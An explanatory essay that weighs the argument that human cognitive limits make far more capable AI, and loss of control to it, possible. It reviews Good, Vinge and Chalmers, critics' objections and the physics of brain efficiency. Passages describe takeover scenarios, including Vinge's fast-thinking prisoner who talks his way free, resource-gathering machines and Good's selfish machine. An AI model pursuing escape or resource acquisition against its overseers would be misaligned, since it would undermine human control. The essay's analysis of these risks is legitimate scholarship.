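# Human limits, far more capable machine minds and merging with them: are these grounds for concern about advanced AI?

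## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of machines that do work that people need intelligence to do. One long-standing worry about AI starts from the limits of the human brain. Nerve cells are slower than electronic parts, the skull limits the brain's size, and natural selection shaped the brain for survival and reproduction rather than for work such as physics. Engineers face different constraints, so they may build machines that think far better than any person, and people might then lose control over their own future. Some who fear this outcome, and some who welcome it, propose merging human minds with the machines.

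Put that way, the worry runs several claims together. It is easier to judge as six steps:

1. Biology and evolutionary history limit human thinking.
2. Engineered systems need not share these limits.
3. Systems far more capable than people are therefore possible.
4. Greater capability brings power over others.
5. That power is dangerous if the system's aims, its builders' motives or the moment of its arrival are wrong.
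6. Merging human minds with machines either removes the danger or does not.

Steps 1 and 2 don't justify the "therefore" in step 3. A machine free of the brain's limits may have limits of its own, and nothing so far shows that those are higher. Someone has to argue that minds more capable than the best human ones are possible and that engineers can find a way to build them. Step 4 also needs an argument, because skill at solving problems is different from power over people, and many brilliant mathematicians have had very little power. Step 5 is only conditional, so it becomes a warning only if one can show that bad aims, bad motives or bad timing are likely enough to matter.

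Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, remarks on the subject's religious undertones, but holds that a risk with so high an impact deserves discussion even if its probability is very low. Justifying spending or a change in the law takes more than that. Suppose that step 5 predicts that something will in fact be wrong, and that each of the first five steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then about one in three. At 50 per cent each, it is one in 32, which is still a high enough risk to ground an airline. But the argument needs all five steps, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any one of them.

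### The basic terms

*Architecture* means the parts of a thinking system, how they connect and how the system learns. An office where every letter crosses one manager's desk has a different architecture from one where ten clerks work side by side and train each other. A quicker manager would get the letters out sooner without changing the office's architecture.

*Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program on a phone can beat a grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have that sort of lead in law, chemistry, sales and most other mental work.

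*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its designers or users intend. Parents who pay a child a coin for every empty plate have an alignment problem if the child hides the peas instead of eating them, because they rewarded empty plates when they wanted the child to eat. Müller's example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

The remaining terms belong to step 6. *Merging* means joining a human mind with machine intelligence so closely that the two act as one system. A driver who follows a phone's spoken directions has not merged with the phone, because the driver can notice a wrong direction and ignore it. A person's two eyes are closer to the idea, because together they supply a single view. A *brain–computer interface* is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals into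 it. The cochlear implant, which gives some deaf people hearing, is similar, but it sends signals to the hearing nerve rather than the brain itself. *Whole-brain emulation* means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, much as a laptop program can imitate an old games console closely enough to run its games.

### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good worked out the core of the argument over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected machines that design better machines to set off an "explosion", leading to either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. This is the goal now called alignment, but he did not say how to achieve it.

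In a widely quoted passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

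Good's first sentence declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the machine at a million Keyneses, adding that "the sign is uncertain". He also thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine as clever as a human being, double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. This was his answer to people who saw no point in building a human-level machine when human brains are easier to make in the usual way. He offered no derivation, but the guess matters because it treats the human level as nothing special. His predicted dates were wrong. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had guessed 1978, and in the 1965 essay he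 thought the machine more likely than not to be built before 2000.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, discussed the same runaway process and called its arrival "the Singularity" because he thought existing models of the future would stop working at that point. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, expected it between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He described four ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI alone, because evolution has already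 solved the hardest development problems in humans. Merging was therefore discussed early on as a way to reach superhuman intelligence, and only later as a protection against it.

Vinge also distinguished between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity, and step 2 depends on this distinction. Weak superhumanity is a mind like a human one, running faster. Strong superhumanity is something more than speed, though Vinge admitted that he could not say exactly what. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. However fast it ran, the dog's mind would still have the wrong architecture. Even so, speed alone could bring power. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice"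 that would incidentally set him free.

Chalmers (2010), a philosopher, set out the argument as premises in *The Singularity* so that opponents could see what they have to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claimed that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualified each claim with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

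The move from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because, as he observes, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Whole-brain emulation is not extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, because if it ever yields a human-level system, engineers can probably improve the learning procedure and run it for longer.

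The move from AI+ to AI++ needs a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations multiply the starting level almost 14,000 times. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he thinks it more likely that people or machines would prevent one by choosing not to go on.

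The six-step argument doesn't depend on the explosion. Step 3 requires only that far more capable systems be possible, and fifty years of steady improvement would satisfy it. The explosion would change how much time people have to react, which is part of step 5. Chalmers quotes Good's passage without the closing clause about docility. He doesn't need the clause at that point, because he is asking whether the explosion would occur, but anyone asking whether it would be dangerous does need it.

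### Possible or likely, capable or dangerous

In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch found no discernible principle that would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive. He was claiming that such a machine is possible, in the sense of being consistent with the laws of nature, but a possible machine may never be built. Predicting whether and when anyone will build it requires evidence about methods, money and politics.

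A machine can also be dangerous without being superintelligent. In a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Koch wrote that the danger lies in a machine's ultimate goals, not in how smart it is. His example is a quite narrow program told to maximise return on investment at all costs, which might trigger a war after hedging the right stocks. The argument must also show that great intelligence would not by itself make a machine good. Müller points out that the case for risk assumes this, usually through the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

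"Greed" needs the most care because people use the word for two unrelated things. In a machine, it would mean a tendency to gather energy, materials and money because they help with nearly any task. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, and it need not involve any appetite. The Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, dismissed the resentful robot of fiction and saw a more plausible danger in machines' use of scarce resources that people need to live. Good had toyed with the idea of a "selfish" machine that refuses to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine enlarge itself instead, a remedy that would alarm many later writers.

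In the builders, greed is the ordinary profit motive and its military equivalent. Koch expected firms and governments to build ever smarter machines in order to beat their opponents and maximise their own gain. A builder's motives don't settle whether its machine is harmful, since a greedy company can sell a harmless product and a charity could build a machine that strips the neighbourhood of electricity. Engineers would have to change the machine's aims, while lawmakers would have to change the builders' incentives. Both problems can occur together if a company in a hurry to sell skips the work on the machine's aims.

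### Which step do the critics reject?

Almost everyone accepts that human thinking has limits, but some dispute that engineered systems can escape them. Chalmers cites J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose as holding that no computer could do what a human mind does. Lucas argued this from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. John Searle and Ned Block object instead that even a perfect imitation of a brain might lack a mind. Their objection doesn't affect the six steps, because a machine with no inner life could still plan better than its makers.

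Others attack step 3 by questioning whether there is a single scale of intelligence. Müller complains that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which every agent can be ranked. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) spell out the objection that learning, reasoning, language and creativity may not add up to one thing that a machine could have more of. Chalmers had tried to restate the argument without such a scale. His version requires only that one capacity, such as programming, helps to produce more of itself, and that some other capacity people care about rises with it.

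Cappelen and colleagues divide the ways humanity might survive AI into four. Scientific barriers may halt progress, or humanity may ban the research, and in both cases extremely powerful systems never appear. If such systems do appear, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any that aim to destroy it. Any one of the four is enough for humanity to survive. Someone who counts on a ban can accept that far more capable systems are possible and deny only that anyone will build them.

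Step 4, from capability to power, attracts fewer objections. Chalmers allows that a runaway gain in programming skill might not bring a matching gain in skill at waging war or making peace. The computer scientist Yann LeCun accepts that machines could have the skill but doubts it would give them an advantage. In the interviews analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects personal AI assistants to screen out other machines' attempts at persuasion, much as a spam filter does.

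Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about human survival, 40 per cent concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. Podcast guests are not a sample of expert opinion, but the split fits the argument's structure, since steps 3 to 5 consist of causal claims and forecasts. Ten speakers on the optimistic side saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, an objection about likelihood and timing. Six chains of reasoning were instead objections to step 5, on the grounds that AI is designed by people, not shaped by evolution, and so lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm.

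Followers of Immanuel Kant have a different reason to resist step 5. If a fully rational being is also a moral one, greater intelligence may bring better conduct. Other critics accept the danger but attribute it entirely to people, so they keep the part of step 5 about builders' motives and drop the part about the machine's aims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs their argument that AI can threaten humanity's survival only through human frailty, that there are good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway, and that scenarios of machine takeover therefore need little separate attention. The paper calls the last inference debatable.

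People who take the earlier steps seriously disagree about merging. Vinge had hoped that Intelligence Amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but concluded that he could promise only that it would give people more options. Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for people in a world of far more capable machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, and thought that people who wanted to keep pace with the machines in the long run would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

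## What limits human thinking?

The first step of the argument is that biology and evolutionary history limit human thinking. How much follows from this depends on the kind of limit. Some limits come from the physics of nerve cells and would hold in any brain built from them. Others exist because our ancestors got by without anything better, and people might find a way around those.

### Speed, energy and space

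A nerve cell, or neuron, signals by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the typical rate in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at only a few spikes a second. The cells that carry signals out of the eye can reach about 50 spikes a second under strong stimulation.

The spikes also travel slowly. In *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) imaged about 400,000 human nerve fibres with an electron microscope and estimated their speeds from their thickness. The median was 3.4 metres a second in the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain and 2.7 in the short fibres between neighbouring areas, which is roughly jogging pace. At 2.7 metres a second, a spike takes 14.8 thousandths of a second to cover the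 4 centimetres between the area that controls movement and the area that registers touch. The team did not record live signals, and the five donors were 60 to 78 years old when they died. But even at twice the estimated speeds, the spikes would travel no faster than a fit cyclist.

Energy also limits human thinking, because the body has to supply energy to every neuron it adds. The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories the body burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. In newborns the share is 65 per cent. A resting adult burns about 100 watts, so the brain runs on about 20, as much as a dim light bulb. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* gives the same figure for the cortex alone.

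Skull size is a more doubtful limit. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and the usual explanation of difficult human births is that upright walking favours a narrow pelvis while a large brain favours a wide one. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues disputed this in 2012, arguing that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's body can supply, and that wider hips would not make walking much more tiring. In any case, the brain does most of its growing after birth, and surgeons can now deliver a baby whose head doesn't fit.

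People far more often run into the limits of *working memory*, which holds what they are thinking about at the moment. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that it holds seven items, give or take two. Someone who multiplies 4,738 by 926 in their head may know every step of the method and still fail because they forget the early results before adding them up.

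### Why not a bigger or denser brain?

Adding neurons does not always improve thinking. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which sit further apart and need longer fibres, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker fibres are faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. At that rate, doubling the speed takes four times the energy.

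Thick fibres also take up room. As brains get larger, wiring fills a growing share of them, leaving a smaller share for the parts of the cells that do the computing. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* explains that the fibres don't thicken enough to make up for their greater length, so long-distance delays still increase. Large brains are divided into specialised areas with few direct connections between them. The theorist Mark Changizi regards this division as a way of coping with the wiring problem, though biologists long took it for a mark of intelligence. Having few long connections is a drawback, because those that remain seem to matter a great deal. In a study of 29 people, Edward Bullmore's group found that those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory.

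Packing neurons closer together would shorten the distances between them, but primate brains are already densely packed. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that most primate neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. A human brain fits 86 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms.

Shrinking neurons further makes them unreliable. A spike starts when ion channels, tiny protein gates in the cell's surface, open and let charged atoms through. Heat can also open these gates at random. In a large cell with many gates, the errors average out, but in a very small cell, a single gate opening by chance can set off a spike. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that compartments less than five thousandths of a millimetre across fire more than ten times a second without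 any input. Compartments that small also seem to have too little room for the mitochondria that would power their spikes.

The same noise affects thinner fibres. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated a fibre 0.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, about the average for one common type in the cerebellum. It produced about one false spike a second. The timing of real spikes also became less precise as they travelled, reducing the information each carried from 3.5 bits to 2.6 after 2 millimetres. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false spikes are so frequent that they drown out the message. Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that the threshold was higher, at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. On either figure, the brain's thinnest fibres have little room to shrink.

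A bigger brain also needs more food. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend eight hours a day foraging. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could support more neurons only because they learned to cook, about 1.5 million years ago, which gave them more calories from the same food.

These constraints explain why evolution could not simply keep scaling the brain up, but they don't prove that the human brain is as good as a brain can be. Balasubramanian describes diminishing returns, not a hard limit. Most of the constraints also depend on the brain's materials. Engineers can try another material when one causes trouble, but living things have to work with the kind of cell they inherited some 600 million years ago.

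### What evolution adds

Natural selection favours a better brain only while the improvement, on balance, helps an animal leave more descendants. Zheng and Meister point out that our ancestors lived where the world changed slowly enough for human reactions to suffice. Reactions that suffice in one environment can be too slow in a faster one, as a snail's are on a motorway.

Selection also has to build on what already exists. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food and away from predators, and people may be using a descendant of that navigation system to do algebra. One hint of this is that memory champions typically memorise a long string of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the digits along the route, which turns memorising into a navigation task.

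Scientists have made mice with better memories by increasing the amount of a single type of receptor in the brain. If such a small change helps, why have people not evolved it already? One answer is that mental abilities involve two kinds of trade-off.

In the first, too much of an ability spoils the very task it is for. Suppose that someone is picking berries from one bush after another. The haul from a bush after *t* seconds is *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), so the berries come quickly at first and then run out, and walking to the next bush takes *T* = 5 seconds. The picker's average haul per second is *F*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*). It is highest when the current bush yields berries no faster than that average:

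*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

With these numbers, it is best to leave after about 2.9 seconds, which gives an average of 0.104 a second. Leaving after one second gives 0.075, and leaving after ten gives 0.067. So more persistence helps a picker who leaves too early but harms one who already leaves at the right time.

Attention seems to work similarly. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a wakefulness-promoting drug, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues found that amphetamines helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers worse.

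In the second form, improving one ability weakens another. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii whose memory had no limits that Luria could find. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at recognising faces, because he noticed every change of expression and each one made the face look different. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, a review of research on animals, warns against assuming that selection always favours the smarter individual, since extra brainpower takes space and energy and can interfere with other abilities. Once selection has settled on the best compromise between two traits, pushing one further does more harm than good.

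But "best" here means best for leaving descendants in the conditions of the past. Calories are now cheap in much of the world, and understanding quantum mechanics would not have helped early humans have more children. The trade-offs make it unlikely that anyone will find a large improvement without drawbacks, but they don't show that the drawbacks would be too great for people today.

### Ten bits a second

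All these constraints concern the brain's parts. Zheng and Meister instead measured the whole person by *throughput*, the rate at which a person or device turns information into distinct choices. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Throughput is the information *I* in

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

where *H*(*A*) is an observer's uncertainty about the person's next action, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is what remains of that uncertainty once the observer knows the whole context, including the task. If the person makes no mistakes, the task settles every action and the second term is zero.

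Take a typist copying a manuscript. A very good one types 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 characters a word that is 10 keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, which suggests about 5 bits for each keystroke, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1. After "the next let", hardly anyone needs to see the "ter". So the typist's throughput is

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second.

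How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, since it makes no difference to the text. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

The fingers don't seem to be the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister tested this with people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they look first and move afterwards. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. The record holder, Tommy Cherry, inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65 ÷ 5.5, or about 11.8 bits a second. He then solved it in a little over 7 seconds. If his hands had been holding him back, we would expect the moving to take much longer than the looking.

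Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing the right response to a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Fast, accurate arm movements in the laboratory | 10–12 |
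| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest figure is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits a second" is only an order of magnitude. The figures differ partly because they are counted differently. The figure of 39 for speech includes much of the predictable content that the typist's figure excludes. An English narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits a second by the typist's method. Most people are slower than the champions in the table. The New York Times (2024) describes a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers whose average typing speed was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a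 Perceptual Decision Making Task*, also estimated the capacity to select what the mind deals with first at 3 to 4 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister are interested in a gap so large that a factor of ten hardly matters. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain uses roughly one bit in every hundred million that reach it. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, which is also the rate for a whole person.

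Many people feel sure they take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister reply that anyone with a photographic memory would win every memory contest, which nobody does. A scene seems sharp all over only because the eyes can turn to any part of it and find detail there.

They also doubt that people absorb much information unconsciously. When researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, the kittens' brains partly rewired to match. Even a kitten that adapted perfectly would have learned only that lines fall within a 40-degree range out of a possible 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information.

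### One thought at a time

The eye and the early visual areas of the brain handle thousands of patches of a scene at once, whereas deliberate thought deals with one matter at a time. Someone who has to respond to two signals in quick succession finishes with the first before starting on the second. A guest at a party can follow any one of a dozen conversations, but not two at once. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give them an enormous advantage.

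Zheng and Meister's explanation starts with the sea creature looking for food. An animal can be in only one place and move in one direction at a time, so it never needs to plan several routes from several places at once. If abstract thinking evolved from the same machinery, it may have inherited the restriction. This would explain the restriction's origin, but not what keeps it in place in a modern brain.

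A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the limit either. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as a monkey does. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, an area used for planning and making decisions, has as many as 5,000 flies. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource in the brain, but Markus Meister complains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that nobody has made a good case for what that resource is. He suggests that the neurons may be used for switching between tasks. A driver, for example, glances from the mirror to the speedometer to the road and needs a different 10 bits of information from each.

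Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past this speed limit. Nobody knows what causes the limit, as Zador admits, so nobody can be sure that engineering won't get past it.

### What the ten bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would make the rate vastly higher, though he finds Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in 2025 titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites that reply as an example of resistance to Zheng and Meister's claim.

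*Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) had already criticised the standard laboratory tests of movement, which supply the 10 to 12 bits in the table. Those tests measure how well people hit targets set by someone else, but not how they move freely or use several parts of the body at once. Dancing involves both, and Zheng and Meister leave it out because they see no clear way to define its throughput.

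The two sides are partly counting different things. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of solving a Rubik's cube. An expert makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also takes fast, intricate gripping, balancing and correcting by touch, but these movements carry out a decision already made, so they add nothing to the count of bits. Ten bits a second is therefore an estimate of how fast people choose, and the nervous system as a whole processes far more information than that.

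The limit may not be fixed, even for choosing. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) measured the information rate of people following a target, counting only information they could not have predicted. The rate rose as the task got harder, as it would if the brain adjusts its effort to need. If so, measurements from easy tasks will underestimate what people can do. Zheng and Meister partly avoid this problem by relying on record holders, who have every reason to try hard.

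Throughput doesn't measure the quality of a choice, which matters when comparing people with machines. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so any move conveys at most about 5 bits, whether a beginner or the world champion makes it. If both take ten seconds a move, they have the same throughput, but the champion still wins. Low throughput makes people slow at reading and at giving instructions, but it doesn't mean that their thoughts are shallow or that a machine with a thousand times the throughput would think better.

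### Could genetic selection raise the limits?

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks human intelligence has enormous room to grow. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he argues that thousands of places in the genome each slightly affect mental ability. Improving all of them would raise a person's ability by very roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on most IQ tests.) Hsu expects parents to raise their children's intelligence first by selecting embryos and later by editing the embryos' DNA, and he thinks this will probably have begun by 2050.

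Coin tosses show how such a huge number can arise. Ten thousand tosses give 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Getting all heads would be 5,000, or 100 standard deviations, above that average. Nobody will ever see that happen by chance, but someone could turn all the coins to heads by hand in an afternoon. The same calculation applies to genes if 10,000 genetic variants each add a small, equal and independent amount to intelligence.

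The weak point is the assumption that the effects of the variants keep adding up. Everyone geneticists have tested is within a few standard deviations of the average. The effects may simply add up in that range, but this is poor evidence about what happens at 100 standard deviations. A breeder who found that each of a thousand genes made a horse slightly taller could not conclude that a horse with all of them would be as tall as a house, because its legs would break before it grew that tall. A brain with every favourable variant would still be made of neurons, with the same noisy ion channels and fibres that use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski says that improving one thing in the brain makes something else worse.

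Some of the variants may also do harm. A gene variant that protects against malaria in people with one copy causes sickle cell disease in people with two. *Genomic trade-offs* examines whether some of the changes that gave humans their mental abilities also raise the risk of autism and schizophrenia. If so, selecting strongly for intelligence could also select for those conditions.

These objections are much stronger against an IQ of 1,000 than against a modest gain. Most combinations of human genes have never occurred, and some would surely produce people cleverer than any who have lived. But an embryo selected today needs about 25 years to become a researcher. Hsu himself expects that ordinary people will lose track of what is going on and that machines may eventually surpass enhanced people.

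### Writing, tools and institutions

People have always had aids to thinking outside their brains. A child with pencil and paper can multiply 4,738 by 926, because the paper holds the early results while the child works on the next ones. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would collect less than 4 gigabytes, and any large library holds far more. People can also teach each other methods such as long multiplication without waiting for genes to change. Cooking is another tool that spread by teaching, and if Herculano-Houzel is right, it allowed the human brain to reach its present size.

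People can communicate more through language than its low bit rate suggests. As Jiang observes, a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. For example, "Same as last year" takes about 17 bits at the typist's rate, but it can settle a family's holiday plans.

Institutions get round the restriction that a person can have only one thought at a time. Meister says the gap between the senses and behaviour would be less striking if a person could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and a company with 1,000 employees does roughly that. Hardly anyone understands quantum physics well, but billions use phones that depend on it, because the few who do work with others who know about glass or shipping.

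There is no fixed limit on what people can achieve together, but each person is still limited, and no amount of hiring gives a company one mind that holds everything its members know. A thousand employees making choices at 10 bits a second produce 10,000 bits a second in total, while their director can read at about 40. Much as with adding neurons, adding staff means that a growing share of the effort goes into communication.

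A machine that outthinks an unaided person may still be less capable than a research institute, so testing it against lone individuals will make it seem more capable than it is. But a machine could also use the libraries and instruments that extend human thinking, and it could read much faster than people do.

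## Is the brain already close to what physics allows?

Step 2 of the argument is that engineered systems need not share the brain's limits. But the laws of physics limit every machine. If evolution has already brought the brain close to what physics allows, engineers can improve on it only a little, and the far more capable systems of step 3 may be impossible or too expensive to run.

Brains evolved under strong pressure to save energy, because an ancestor who could think equally well on less food had a better chance of surviving a famine. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert reasons from the brain's heavy energy use that it is presumably highly efficient. But it may be highly efficient for something made of neurons and still fall far short of the best possible machine. To find out whether it does, we need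 to compare it with a limit that doesn't depend on the material.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

The *Landauer limit* is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit at a given temperature. Someone who adds 2 and 3, writes down 5 and throws away the original numbers has erased information, because 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. Physics doesn't let the information vanish altogether. It passes into the surroundings as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit costs at least

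*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so

*E* = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

Experimenters have since come close to this minimum with a tiny particle held in a laser beam, as *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) describes. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

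How many bits the brain actually erases depends on what we count. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a long online essay, starts from about 2 × 10^14 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Each is active about once every two seconds, which makes 10^14 synaptic events a second. A synapse also strengthens or weakens the signal, so Cannell treats each event as at least one multiplication and perhaps as many as ten simple operations. About 100,000 ions (charged atoms) cross into the receiving cell each time. Each way of counting gives a different answer:

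| What counts as erasing one bit | Bits per second | Brain's energy use compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of a person's throughput | 10 | 7 × 10^20 times |
| One synaptic event | 10^14 | 70 million times |
| One bit in ten 8-bit operations per synaptic event | 8 × 10^15 | about 800,000 times |
| One ion crossing at a synapse | 10^19 | about 700 times |

The brain looks efficient in the last row because the calculation counts every ion as useful work, but the brain may not need so many. The physicist Jess Riedel raises this problem in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). Living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits, and Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the Landauer limit.

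*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the gap at roughly a factor of a million. It counts the brain's work in floating-point operations, the standard unit of computer arithmetic. Each operation handles many bits, so comparing it one for one with a single-bit erasure overstates the gap. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons mean nothing until someone specifies the system's boundary, the acceptable noise level and which energy use to count.

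### Do reliable signals and wiring leave any slack?

Cannell argues that the bare Landauer limit is the wrong benchmark, because a machine that used so little energy per bit would make too many errors to be useful. At room temperature the limit is about 0.02 electronvolts, and a switch using only that much energy gives the wrong result 49 per cent of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Highly reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the limit.

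Sending signals along wires also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. The model's predictions match the energy that wires in real chips use. By this model, all the brain's wiring together needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell estimates that the synapses need about as much again, because multiplying to 8-bit precision with a continuously varying signal takes around 100,000 charged particles. He puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts and concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size.

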